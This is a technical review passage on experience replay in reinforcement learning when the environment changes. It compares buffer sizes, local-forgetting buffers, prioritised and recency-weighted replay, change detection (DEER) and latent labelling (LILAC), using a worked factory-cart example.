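Agents with neural networks usually keep only their most recent transitions, in a first-in-first-out buffer of fixed size. In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) tested buffer sizes from 100 to one million transitions on three tasks: navigating a grid with walls, landing a simulated spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Pong. The agents trained on ten transitions per step and chose a random action 10% of the time.

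The grid agent that used a table of values learned fastest with a buffer of 100 transitions, and more slowly as the buffer grew to 100,000. The grid agent that used a neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100, did well with 10,000, and failed to find the best route with 100,000 or more. In the landing task, the neural network agent did best with a buffer of 1,000 and failed with 100,000 or more.

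Zhang and Sutton attribute part of the harm from large buffers to delay. If an agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of $m$ transitions, the probability that it replays a new one within $k$ steps is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^k$$

For $k = 100$, this is 63% with a buffer of 100 but only 1% with a buffer of 10,000. An important discovery may therefore take a long time to affect the agent's behaviour. The proposed remedy, combined experience replay, puts the newest transition in every batch. This made the table-based agents much less sensitive to buffer size. It also helped the networks with large buffers on the grid and in the landing task, but helped little in Pong. After a change in the environment, it would guarantee one current transition in each batch of ten, but the other nine would be as likely to be outdated as before.

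A large buffer can slow learning even in a simple task. In *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Zou (2017) derived equations for an agent that moves along a line and learns a reward that rises steadily with position. With batches of 10, the agent learned best over 1,000 steps with a buffer of about 250 transitions, but with batches of 40, a larger buffer was always better. The best buffer size therefore depends on the batch size as well as the task.

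Fedus and colleagues found no harm from large replay buffers in Atari games. When they reduced Rainbow's buffer from one million to 100,000 transitions and kept the number of updates per game step the same, its median score fell by 31.9%. Increasing the buffer to ten million raised the score by 28.7%. The same increase changed the deep Q-network's score by only 0.1%. They note that this result disagrees with Zhang and Sutton's finding that large buffers are harmful.

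Rainbow benefits from a larger buffer and the deep Q-network does not because Rainbow uses multi-step returns. Its learning target adds up three recorded rewards before using an estimated value, while the deep Q-network's target uses one. In experiments, the deep Q-network benefited from a larger buffer when it was given multi-step returns, and Rainbow no longer did when they were removed. This may be partly because multi-step targets are noisier, and a larger, more varied buffer offsets some of the noise. In a changing environment, these targets would carry an extra risk, because a three-step target is outdated if any one of its steps is.

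These studies can't show how large a buffer should be when the environment changes, because their environments were fixed and every stored transition stayed accurate. In the window formula, $d$ was zero, so the error could only fall as $W$ grew. Where large buffers did harm, the cause must have been something else, such as delay or policy staleness. Where they helped, as in Atari, they might not have helped if the rules of the games had changed. The failures with very small buffers are more likely to carry over to changing environments, since a neural network still needs varied data after a change.

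### Buffer size when the environment changes

Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a deep Q-network in a simulated world where green items gave a reward of 1 when collected and red items gave −1. The two rewards swapped after one million of the two million steps. The default buffer held one million transitions, so it contained some outdated data until the end of the run. They compared it with buffers of 100,000 and 5,000 transitions, which contained only new data once that many steps had passed after the swap.

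They also varied exploration. By default, the agent began with entirely random actions, reduced their share to 5% over the first tenth of the run, and kept it there. In the alternative, which they call informed exploration, the agent restarted this schedule when the rewards swapped. The default agent failed to recover from the swap, but agents with both a smaller buffer and informed exploration did.

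An agent that deletes old records still has to discover the new rewards, which may be why exploration mattered so much. An agent with a small buffer soon learns that green items now give a reward of −1. To learn that red items now give +1, it must collect some, but it spent the first half of the run learning to avoid them. If only 5% of its actions are random, it rarely collects one by accident and may end up collecting nothing.

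Steinparz and colleagues conclude that exploration was decisive for the deep Q-network's robustness. However, they never combined informed exploration with the default buffer, so their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of exploration from that of the buffer. They also report that soft Q-learning, a related method that rewards the agent for varying its actions, tended to do better than the deep Q-network after changes in what the agent observed, even with the default buffer.

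Steinparz and colleagues tested buffers of 1,000 to 100,000 transitions on two kinds of change to the environment, each occurring every 500,000 steps. When the change rotated the agent's view by 90 degrees, agents with smaller buffers recovered quickly. When it altered the colours of the items and the background, smaller buffers helped only slightly, possibly because the new colours show which environment a transition came from, so old transitions do little harm. A buffer could also be too small, and the researchers say that the best size depends on the time between changes.

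In other runs, the rewards swapped every 100,000 steps, and the deep Q-network failed with its default buffer. When full, that buffer would have covered ten periods, five under each rule. If the agent had collected both colours equally often in every period, the average recorded reward for each colour would have been zero, giving the agent no reason to prefer either.

The smaller buffers and informed exploration worked because the experimenters knew when the rewards would swap, which an agent in use rarely knows. The sliding-window and restart algorithms explore again as a result of forgetting. Once an action's records have left the window, or a restart has reset its value, the algorithm assigns that action an optimistic value and tries it again. A deep Q-network does not become optimistic about an action when old transitions leave its buffer, so a smaller buffer alone does not prompt it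 to retry an action it has learned to avoid.

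## What if only part of the environment has changed?

A smaller buffer discards old records from everywhere, including places where nothing has changed. Suppose the reward for delivering to bay A drops, and the factory cart keeps delivering there for a while. Soon nearly all of its newest records are about bay A, so a small buffer loses the records of bay B and the aisles that lead to it. The cart needs those records to switch to bay B.

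### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test for this situation in *The LoCA Regret*. They based it on neuroscience experiments that check whether a person or animal plans with an internal model of its surroundings or repeats whatever brought a reward before. The test is mainly for agents with a world model, a learned predictor of the next state and reward. Such an agent plans by using the predictions to choose actions or update its value estimates. If it plans well, it should be able to observe a change in one place and adjust its behaviour everywhere.

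The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching a goal earns a reward, and all other steps earn nothing. Around T1 is a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test to these steps:

1. T1 is worth 4 and T2 is worth 2. The agent starts each training run at a random place and learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
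2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, while T2 stays at 2. Nothing tells the agent that this has happened.
3. Every training run now starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent sees the new reward many times but sees nothing outside the zone.
4. At intervals before and after the change, the experimenters pause learning and measure the agent's average return from starting points all over the environment.

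An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return both before and after the change. To pass, it must head for T2 from places it hasn't visited since the change, which requires combining new records of T1 with old records of everything else. The rewards match those of bays A and B in the earlier example.

The original version had a further phase, in which the agent could train everywhere again, and scored only that phase. At each evaluation, the experimenters started the agent roughly midway between the goals and recorded the fraction $f_i$ of runs that reached T2 in time. With $\Delta$ training steps between evaluations, the score is

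$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

An agent that always failed for the first 2,000 steps and always succeeded afterwards would have a regret of 2,000. An ideal planner would have a regret of zero, because it would go to T2 from the start.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, which learns a model and searches ahead with it, and which held the best results on Atari games at the time. They used a version of Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the hilltop, and T2 was standing almost still in the valley. MuZero's lowest regret was about 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a method that learns action values without a model. MuZero did better, but it still needed retraining on a simple task after it had seen the change. The researchers also tried PlaNet, an agent that plans with a learned world model, but gave it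 no score because it couldn't solve the task.

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, a related agent, on a task that suited them better. Each controlled a simulated two-part arm from camera images and had to hold the arm's tip on one of two targets. Both learned the task before the change but failed to adapt after it.

### Poor planning and poor models

An agent can fail the test because it plans badly or because its model is wrong. Wan and colleagues separated these causes in a small grid world where agents kept their models and values in tables. They compared three model-based agents that learned about equally well before the change. Two of them had the same model, which predicted a single step ahead. The first updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step, and it adapted. The second updated only the value of the state it was in. After the change it was always in the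 zone around T1, so its values for the rest of the grid stayed the same. Wan and colleagues suspect that MuZero has a similar weakness, because it updates values only for states it has visited.

The third agent updated random states, but its model predicted two steps ahead. The agent's position after two steps depends on its second action, so the model had learned what happens when the agent follows its old policy of going to T1. The old records were accurate, but when a model's predictions depend on the policy, an outdated policy causes planning errors. In a similar grid, van Seijen and colleagues measured a regret of about 1,700 with a one-step model, 25,000 with a two-step model and 35,000 with a five-step model.

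Both agents that failed in Wan and colleagues' grid did worse than Sarsa(λ). Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth between the goals and earned nothing. A partly updated agent can therefore do worse than one that hasn't adapted at all.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a different problem, which came from the data used to train their models. Wan and colleagues found further evidence for this in Mountain Car. Their agent passed when it used a simple linear model, in which learning about one state affected predictions for only a few others. When they replaced the linear model with neural networks trained from a replay buffer, the agent failed with every buffer size they tried.

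### Why large buffers interfere and small ones forget

Without replay, a neural network forgets what it has learned about places the agent no longer visits. But after a local change, a large replay buffer still contains old records of the changed place. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) showed both problems by mapping the rewards that DreamerV2 predicted across the arm task at the end of training.

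DreamerV2 with a large first-in-first-out buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. This error is interference, which outdated data cause when a model is trained on old and new data together. The overestimate makes T1 seem better than T2, as with bay A at a stale share of one half.

With a small buffer, the model correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. But the buffer had filled up with records from the zone around T1, and the model had completely forgotten the reward at T2, so a planner using this model has no reason to go there.

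Telling the agent when the change happens doesn't solve the problem. Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50,000 steps of random actions. The agent could no longer leave the zone, so all the new records came from there. DreamerV2 learned the correct reward for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that a medium-sized buffer worked only briefly. They tested several sizes in an 8-by-8 grid, with 300,000 training steps before the change and 1.5 million after it. With buffers of 900,000 and 1.8 million transitions, the agent came close to the best possible return after the change and then got worse. The smaller buffer lost its last pre-change transition 900,000 steps after the change, and the researchers attribute the decline to such losses.

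The larger buffer had room for every transition in the run, so that explanation can't apply to it. More likely, new records outnumbered the old ones in the training batches. By the end, five sixths of the buffer came from after the change, and so from a zone of just four cells. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe this as a separate problem, in which random sampling skews a model towards whatever is most common in the buffer. In their Mountain Car runs, an agent whose buffer kept all 4.5 million transitions still ended with wrong predictions for T2.

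### The local-forgetting buffer

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed deleting old records only near new ones. Directional forgetting, a counterpart in adaptive control, discounts old data only in the directions that new data cover.

The method needs a measure of which states are near each other. At the start of training, the agent acts at random and uses the resulting data to train a network $f$, which turns each state $s$ into a short list of numbers called an embedding. For each state, the training data include a state $s'$ one action away and a set of other states $\bar s$. The network learns by contrastive learning, which brings the embeddings of related items together and pushes those of unrelated items apart. It minimises the sum, over the training examples, of

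$$\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert^2 + \Big(\beta - \sum_{\bar s}\lVert f(s)-f(\bar s)\rVert^2\Big)^2$$

The first term brings the embeddings of neighbouring states together. The second keeps the total squared distance to the other states close to a positive number $\beta$, so the network can't satisfy the first term by giving every state the same embedding. The distance between two embeddings then reflects how many actions separate the states. Two spots on opposite sides of a shelf may be a metre apart, but they count as distant if the cart has to drive around the aisle to get between them.

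The agent then keeps the network fixed and follows these steps each time it records a new transition:

1. It computes the embedding of the transition's starting state.
2. It measures the distance from this embedding to that of every stored transition's starting state, and selects the stored transitions within a threshold distance, $D_{\text{local}}$.
3. If the number of these neighbours has reached a cap, $N_{\text{local}}$, it deletes the oldest of them.
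4. It stores the new transition together with its embedding.

Suppose the cart uses a cap of 100, and the neighbourhood of bay A holds 100 old deliveries that each earned 4. Each new delivery earns 1 and replaces an old one. After 67 new deliveries, 33% of the records of A are stale and the learned value is 1.99, so the cart switches to bay B if training keeps up with the data. A first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions took about 667,000 steps to reach the same point. With the cap, the records of bay B and its aisles remain in the buffer throughout.

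The cap works like a sliding window for each place, measured in visits instead of time. The buffer keeps older records of rarely visited places, and no place can fill it, however often the agent goes there. This corrects both the interference and the skew in the training batches.

However, the rule compares only starting states, so a new record of one action can delete an old record of a different action taken in the same place. The buffer may lose all its records of an action that the agent rarely tries, even if those records are still accurate.

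### Results with local forgetting

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues first tested deep Dyna-Q, an agent that trains a neural-network model on stored transitions and uses the model's predictions to update its action values. They averaged the results over ten runs. In Mountain Car, the agent with the local-forgetting buffer came close to the best possible return after the change, while agents with first-in-first-out buffers did not. The local-forgetting buffer held about 30,000 transitions at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best first-in-first-out buffer. The evaluations started from a small region between the goals, so they didn't test the agent's behaviour everywhere.

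In the 8 by 8 grid, where evaluations started from anywhere, only the local-forgetting agent adapted and stayed close to the best return. The grid has 256 states (64 cells and four directions to face), so a cap of 100 transitions per state gave a buffer of about 25,600 transitions. A first-in-first-out buffer of the same size failed, so the small size alone didn't produce the improvement. Larger caps improved performance after the change.

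The researchers also tried reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything the agent has recorded, in Mountain Car. It failed too. They suggest that the sample retains old records of T1 while records from the zone gradually replace the rest.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 need a more complicated buffer because they train on sequences of steps, and deleting a step would leave a gap. The researchers therefore kept two stores, one of starting states and one of whole sequences, and applied the local rule only to the starting states. When the rule deletes a state, its step stays in the sequence, but the agent stops training on that step's reward. With this buffer, both agents passed the arm test, and DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version in which the targets moved between runs.

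These tests favoured the method because only rewards changed, and acting at random was enough to explore the environment and learn the distances. The agent in the arm task also needed only about 25 actions on average to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that longer tasks would need better planning. The simple version of the method searches the whole buffer at every step, which is slow when the buffer is large.

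A change in dynamics creates two further difficulties. First, the distance function stays fixed after the initial exploration, but the true distances may change. If a new shelf blocks an aisle, two spots that were one action apart may become far apart, and new records from one side would still delete accurate records from the other. Second, the version for sequences removes only outdated rewards, so an outdated movement can stay in a sequence and the model continues to learn from it.

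### Tests with changed dynamics

Alver and colleagues made the LoCA test harder by adding random noise to all the rewards. In one version, they also made the zone around T1 slippery after the change, with a slip probability of 0.2. Agents with local-forgetting buffers still adapted, but more slowly than agents using partial models, the researchers' own method.

An agent with partial models divides the environment into regions and keeps separate records for each. In these tests, it grouped states by their rewards and always arrived at three regions: T1, T2 and everything else. When a classifier detects a reward in a region unlike any the agent has seen before, the agent deletes all the old records for that region and retrains only the part of the model that covers it. Three complete models took three times as much memory and time as one. A version with one shared model and a separate reward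 predictor for each region took about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

The slippery zone is a weak test of changed dynamics. Slipping can't get the agent out of the zone, so it hardly affects whether T1 or T2 is the better goal. The version that retrains only a reward predictor after a change, and freezes the rest of its model, also passed, though it presumably never learned about the slipping. A stronger test would change where actions lead outside the zone, for example by blocking the usual route to T2.

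Newer world models have been tested on larger changes in dynamics, but these changes affected the whole environment. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to control a simulated walking machine and then increased gravity. When gravity doubled, cutting the buffer to the newest 10,000 transitions raised the average return in the later part of training from 256 to 459. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its old transitions recovered to a return of about 900, while the agent that discarded them levelled off at about 716. The experiment covered one task with three runs per condition, but it suggests that old transitions can remain useful even after a change that affects every step.

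Discarding records can also lower returns when nothing has changed. In a control condition with constant dynamics, Yang and colleagues found that training only on the newest 10,000 transitions lowered the return from 936 to 735. Neither study tested a local-forgetting buffer.

### Replaying unfamiliar experience more often

An agent can also keep its old records and change how often it replays each one. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, gave each stored transition $i$ a priority

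$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|L_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

and sampled transitions in proportion to it. Here $v_i$ is the number of times the agent has replayed the transition, and $L_i$ is the world model's error on it. The constant $\beta$, which is unrelated to the one in the embedding formula, was 0.7, and $c$ was 10,000. The first term therefore starts at 10,000 and falls to about 1 after 26 replays. From then on, the priority depends mainly on how badly the model predicts the transition.

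In one experiment, an agent with no external reward explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. With Curious Replay, it had interacted with the ball five times within 50,000 steps, more than six times faster than with uniform sampling. In another, the researchers restricted the movement of simulated machines for the first 500,000 steps and then removed the restrictions. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2's average return was 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

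Curious Replay also raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4 in Crafter, a survival game in which each new tool or material makes further tasks possible. Using only the replay count gave 16.2, and using only the model's error gave 17.3. On 20 control tasks that never changed, Curious Replay made little difference to DreamerV3 but lowered DreamerV2's average from 716 to 644.

Kauvar and colleagues also checked whether favouring new data made the model forget old data. They removed the ball after a million steps, and the model's predictions about it did not get worse. When they also emptied the buffer at that point, the predictions got much worse. Curious Replay kept the old records available and still replayed some of them.

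The researchers say that Curious Replay isn't designed for changes in reward like the one in the LoCA test, and the formula suggests why it might struggle there. All the new records come from the zone around T1, so favouring them would skew the training data further towards that zone. Once the model has learned that T1 is worth 1, an old record with a reward of 4 produces a large error and so gets a higher priority. The formula gives high priority to any record that the model predicts badly, whether it is unfamiliar or out of date.

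## Can an agent tell which stored transitions still hold?

An agent that keeps old transitions can limit the harm they do by weighting or labelling them. Weighting means sampling a transition less often when the agent judges it to be out of date. Labelling means attaching a description of the conditions at the time to each transition, so that the agent's network learns separate values for different conditions. Both methods require evidence of what has changed. The temporal-difference error is the easiest evidence to obtain, since the agent already computes it, but it can be misleading after a change.

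### Why surprise is a poor guide after a change

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed replaying surprising transitions more often. Their agent samples transition $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

where $\delta_i$ is the temporal-difference error from the last time the agent replayed the transition. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every priority above zero, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the priorities count, with $\alpha = 0$ giving uniform sampling. New transitions enter the buffer at the highest current priority, so the agent usually replays them soon. On Atari games, a deep Q-network with prioritised replay beat one with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. The rules of those games are fixed, so a large error often marks something that the agent has yet to learn, such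 as a rare reward.

After the environment changes, a large error may mean that the stored transition no longer holds. At first, new transitions get higher priority because they contradict the agent's old values. Once the values have adapted, the old transitions contradict them instead. Duan and colleagues point out that the agent then samples these old transitions more often. Training can't remove their errors without undoing what the agent has just learned.

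The loading bays show how large the effect can be. A delivery to bay A used to earn 4 and now earns 1. If the cart values A at $v$, the error is $4-v$ on an old record and $v-1$ on a new one. Let $b$ be the fraction of A's records in the buffer that predate the change, and $q$ the stale share among those the cart samples. If the stored errors are up to date, learning settles where

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{4-v}{v-1}\right)^{\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v = 1+3q$$

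Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

Schaul and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.6$ for this form of priority, which gives these results:

| Old records in the buffer | Stale share with priorities | Value of A, uniform sampling | Value of A, with priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 3.70 | 3.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
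| 33% | 39% | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 5% | 1.03 | 1.16 |

Prioritised replay pulls the sampled mixture towards half old and half new, which helps while old records are the majority of the buffer but hurts once they are the minority. The cart switches to bay B only when less than a third of the sampled transitions are stale, so with prioritised replay old records must fall to about 25% of the buffer. That takes 752,000 steps instead of 667,000 in a first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions, and about three million steps instead of two million in a buffer that keeps everything.

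Schaul and colleagues partly offset the priorities with importance weights, which shrink the updates for frequently sampled transitions. They raise the strength of these weights from 0.4 to full strength by the end of training. At 0.4, the cart would switch when old records fall to 28% of the buffer. At full strength, it would switch at one third, as with uniform sampling.

The agent also recomputes a transition's error only when it replays that transition. Just after a change, old transitions still have the small errors from when they were accurate, so the agent rarely draws them. This accidental protection wears off as each replay replaces an old error with a new, larger one.

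Prioritised replay has mixed results even in fixed environments. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) found that it sped up learning when the agent only had to estimate the values of a given policy. When the agent also had to improve its policy, none of the prioritised variants consistently beat uniform replay. One variant used a learned average of the error at each state, so that the agent wouldn't replay records more often just because their rewards were random. At bay A, the errors on old and new records would cancel in that average, so the variant would favour neither.

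Noise in real machines raises a similar concern. *Cloud-Edge Training Architecture for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rejected prioritised replay because it might oversample records corrupted by disturbances, but did not test this.

### Favouring recent transitions

Age is a cruder signal than surprise, but it doesn't reverse once the agent's values adapt. Combined replay uses age in the simplest way, by adding the newest transition to every batch. Zhang and Sutton note that this guarantees immediate use of each new transition with almost no extra computation, whereas prioritised replay doesn't guarantee it even for a transition with the highest priority. They don't expect combined replay to help when the buffer is the right size, and call it "only a workaround".

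Lee and Lee weight the whole buffer by age. In GB-DQN, a transition recorded at step $t_i$ has, at the current step $T$, the priority

$$p_i = c\,(|\delta_i|+\epsilon)^{\kappa} + (1-c)\,e^{-\lambda(T-t_i)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast the recency term decays, $\kappa$ is an exponent close to 1, and $c$, between 0 and 1, balances surprise against recency.

Because the formula adds the two terms, an old transition can keep a high priority for as long as its error stays high. Suppose $c = 0.5$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. A delivery to bay A from 100,000 steps ago, with an error of 3, has a priority of 1.5. A new transition with an error of 0.1 has a priority of 0.55, so the agent samples the outdated delivery nearly three times as often. If the formula multiplied the terms, the old delivery would score about 0.0001 and the new transition 0.1. Lee and Lee argue that the sum approximates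 the product in a large buffer, but here the two rank the transitions in opposite orders. They favour recent data because data from before a change tends to have high errors and so is poor training data afterwards. That is also an argument against the first term, which gives transitions with high errors a higher priority.

GB-DQN's second component freezes the existing networks after each change and trains a new one to correct their combined error. The experimenters supplied the times of the changes. Over five runs on Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing itself upwards, GB-DQN ended with an average return of −140, compared with −155 for a deep Q-network and −150 for one with a short buffer, all with standard deviations between 85 and 89. On Mountain Car it scored −174, compared with −176 for the deep Q-network, and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged machine, it scored 20.2,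 compared with 19.9.

These differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Recency weighting remains plausible, but only GB-DQN used it, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the extra networks. One entry for Mountain Car also looks wrong. It gives a rival method an average of −200, the lowest possible score, with a standard deviation of 19, but the average can only be −200 if every run scored −200, which would make the standard deviation zero. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines freshness with priorities in language-model training.

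### Detecting a change from rewards

Duan and colleagues first try to detect a change in the environment and then estimate which transitions it affects. Their method is called DEER, for Discrepancy of Environment Prioritized Experience Replay.

1. The agent takes its latest 1,000 rewards and divides them into two adjacent windows of 500, one older and one newer.
2. It cuts each window into ten sequences of 50 rewards and trains a small neural network to tell which window a sequence came from.
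3. It scores how well the network separates the windows. If the score reaches a threshold, it places a change point at the boundary between them.
4. It compares its current value function with the one from before the change, and uses the difference to set priorities.

Let $f(\mathbf r)$ be the probability that the network gives to sequence $\mathbf r$ coming from the newer window. The score is

$$S = \log 2 + \tfrac12 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{newer}} \log f(\mathbf r) + \tfrac12 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{older}} \log\big(1-f(\mathbf r)\big)$$

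The score $S$ estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. If the network can only guess, $f$ is one half everywhere and $S$ is zero. If it is always right and certain, $S$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, which $S$ reaches if the network gives the correct window a probability of about 82% each time.

For a state $s$ and action $a$, the difference between the value functions is

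$$D(s,a) = Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the priorities are

$$p = 2\sigma(-|D|) \quad \text{for transitions from before the change}$$

$$p = (1-S)\big(2\sigma(|\delta|)-1\big) + S\big(2\sigma(|D|)-1\big) \quad \text{for transitions from after it}$$

An old record keeps its full priority of 1 if the value of its action hasn't changed, and loses priority the more that value has changed. Bay B is worth 2 before and after the change, so its old records keep a priority of 1. Bay A has fallen from 4 to 1, so the priority of its old records drops to 0.09. DEER raises priorities to the power 0.6 before sampling, so the cart would draw an old record of A about a quarter as often as an old record of B.

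The agent ranks new transitions by a different rule. While the rewards are still shifting and $S$ is high, it favours new transitions whose values have changed most. As $S$ falls, it returns to temporal-difference error, but only to rank transitions recorded since the change, because a large error there is more likely to indicate something worth learning.

### What the value difference misses

An action's value can change while the records of that action remain correct. The aisle that leads to the two bays, ten steps from a junction, hasn't changed, but the value of entering it has fallen from 3.62 to 1.81 because the best delivery at its end is now worth 2 instead of 4. DEER would cut the priority of the old aisle records to 0.28, although all of them are correct and the cart needs them to carry the new value of the bays back to the junction. Local deletion would leave those records alone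 unless the cart drove through the aisle again.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Just after a change, the new value function is still a copy of the old one, so $D$ is zero and every outdated transition keeps its full priority. The agent has to learn about the change before it can lower their priority. If it hasn't returned to a place since the change, its values there may not update, and the outdated transitions from that place may keep their priority.

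The rule would also handle recurring changes poorly, such as grease that stiffens every winter. In January, the agent compares its winter values with those from the warmer months and finds large differences. The rule then lowers the priority of every earlier transition with those states and actions, including the ones from last January, which are accurate again.

The size of the rewards also matters. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged machine runs as fast as it can, Duan and colleagues report returns of about 11,900 over 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that implies action values of around 1,200. A 1% change in such a value, or 12, would cut an old transition's chance of selection to about a thousandth. Unless the software rescales the values first, DEER may come close to discarding most of the old data on this task.

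### How well DEER has worked

Duan and colleagues tested DEER with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that learns a policy for continuous actions and its action values. Across four simulated machines, DEER improved returns by 11.5% over the best competing replay method. On HalfCheetah, they also varied the size of the shift in friction and damping, expressed as a percentage of the shift in their main experiments. The table gives average returns over the first 100,000 steps after the change, with standard deviations over five runs.

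| Replay method | No shift | 50% shift | 200% shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | 11,895 ± 182 | 11,790 ± 284 | 9,856 ± 477 |
| Prioritised replay | 11,835 ± 244 | 10,267 ± 328 | 5,204 ± 764 |
| RB-PER, which favours rarely sampled transitions | 11,754 ± 203 | 10,506 ± 364 | 7,332 ± 319 |
| Combined replay | 11,975 ± 256 | 9,429 ± 199 | 8,044 ± 467 |
| LA3P, another prioritised variant | 11,895 ± 268 | 11,024 ± 787 | 6,615 ± 285 |

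Without a shift, the methods' results are too close to separate, so DEER does no visible harm. With a 50% shift, DEER leads LA3P by 766, slightly less than the standard deviation of LA3P's runs. With a 200% shift, its lead is clear, as it scored 23% more than combined replay and nearly twice as much as prioritised replay.

The comparison lacks uniform replay, but combined replay comes close to it. With batches of 256 transitions and one update per step, uniform sampling would draw each stored transition about once every 2,000 steps, so the one guaranteed draw in combined replay adds little. Prioritised replay did better than combined replay at 50% and much worse at 200%, which suggests that favouring surprising transitions does not always hurt the agent after a change.

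The bay calculation doesn't explain the fall to 5,204 either. During those 100,000 steps at least 83% of the buffer was old, and at that stage priorities should favour new data. Large updates may be part of the reason. Schaul and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter because prioritised sampling picks transitions with large errors. A violent change makes those errors even larger, and Duan and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method.

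The comparison also lacks an agent that empties its buffer when the detector finds a change. Without one, the results can't show whether DEER gains by choosing well among old transitions or just by using fewer of them. All the runs had a single, abrupt change. The reported results include returns but not how often the detector was right or how long it took.

One of the detector's weaknesses is that it can confuse policy staleness with environment staleness. It treats a change in rewards as a sign that the environment has changed, which assumes a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy changes. If the cart suddenly learns to take corners at speed, its rewards rise and the classifier may report a change. DEER would then lower the priority of accurate records wherever the values had risen.

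Some real changes don't affect the rewards the cart receives. If the cart earns a reward only for a delivery, the rewards between deliveries are all zero, whether or not the motor has worn. If a better bay opens in a part of the factory that the cart avoids, the cart's rewards stay the same. Slow wear is also hard to detect, because rewards in adjacent windows are nearly the same. A reward that falls by 0.00001 per step differs by only 0.005 between the two windows, but falls by 10 over a million steps.

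The windows are also small. The classifier learns from 20 sequences of 50 numbers each, and a network can usually find some rule that separates so few examples, even when they come from the same source. If the agent computes the score on the training sequences, as the formula implies, the limit of 50 training rounds may be all that prevents constant false alarms.

### Labelling transitions with hidden conditions

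If each transition is labeled with the conditions it came from, the agent doesn't have to decide whether the transition still holds. The record of a delivery that earned 4 under the old conditions remains correct for those conditions. If the value function takes a label $z$ as an extra input, the cart can learn $Q(s, A, z_{\text{old}}) = 4$ and $Q(s, A, z_{\text{new}}) = 1$ from the same buffer without averaging them. When no sensor measures the cause of a change, the agent has to infer the label from its experience.

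Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, developed a method for this called LILAC. It assumes that conditions stay constant within each episode and shift between episodes according to some learnable pattern. The method adds three networks to soft actor-critic:

- An encoder reads a complete episode and produces a label, which is a short list of numbers.
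- A decoder predicts each reward and next state from the state, the action and the label.
- A predictor estimates the next episode's label from the earlier ones.

The decoder makes the label encode information that the state and action leave out, such as the strength of the wind. Training also penalises labels that differ from the predictor's output, which keeps the sequence of labels predictable. When the agent replays an old episode, it uses the encoder's label for that episode. When it acts in a new episode, it uses the predicted label, because that episode hasn't happened yet.

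Xie and colleagues tested LILAC on a robot arm with a moving target, a running robot with varying wind and target speed, a four-legged robot with varying loads, and a two-dimensional world with changing disturbances. With three runs per method, LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than the alternatives on all four. Soft actor-critic without labels learned an averaged policy, as the mixture argument predicts for a buffer that mixes conditions. PPO, which trains on fresh data instead of a replay buffer, also learned an averaged policy. Discarding old data doesn't help much if the conditions change before the agent can learn them.

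LILAC did about equally well whether the arm's target moved 0.2 or 0.8 radians around a circle between episodes. It matched soft actor-critic when the target stayed still, but did somewhat worse when the target moved. Xie and colleagues attribute this to imprecise predictions of the next label.

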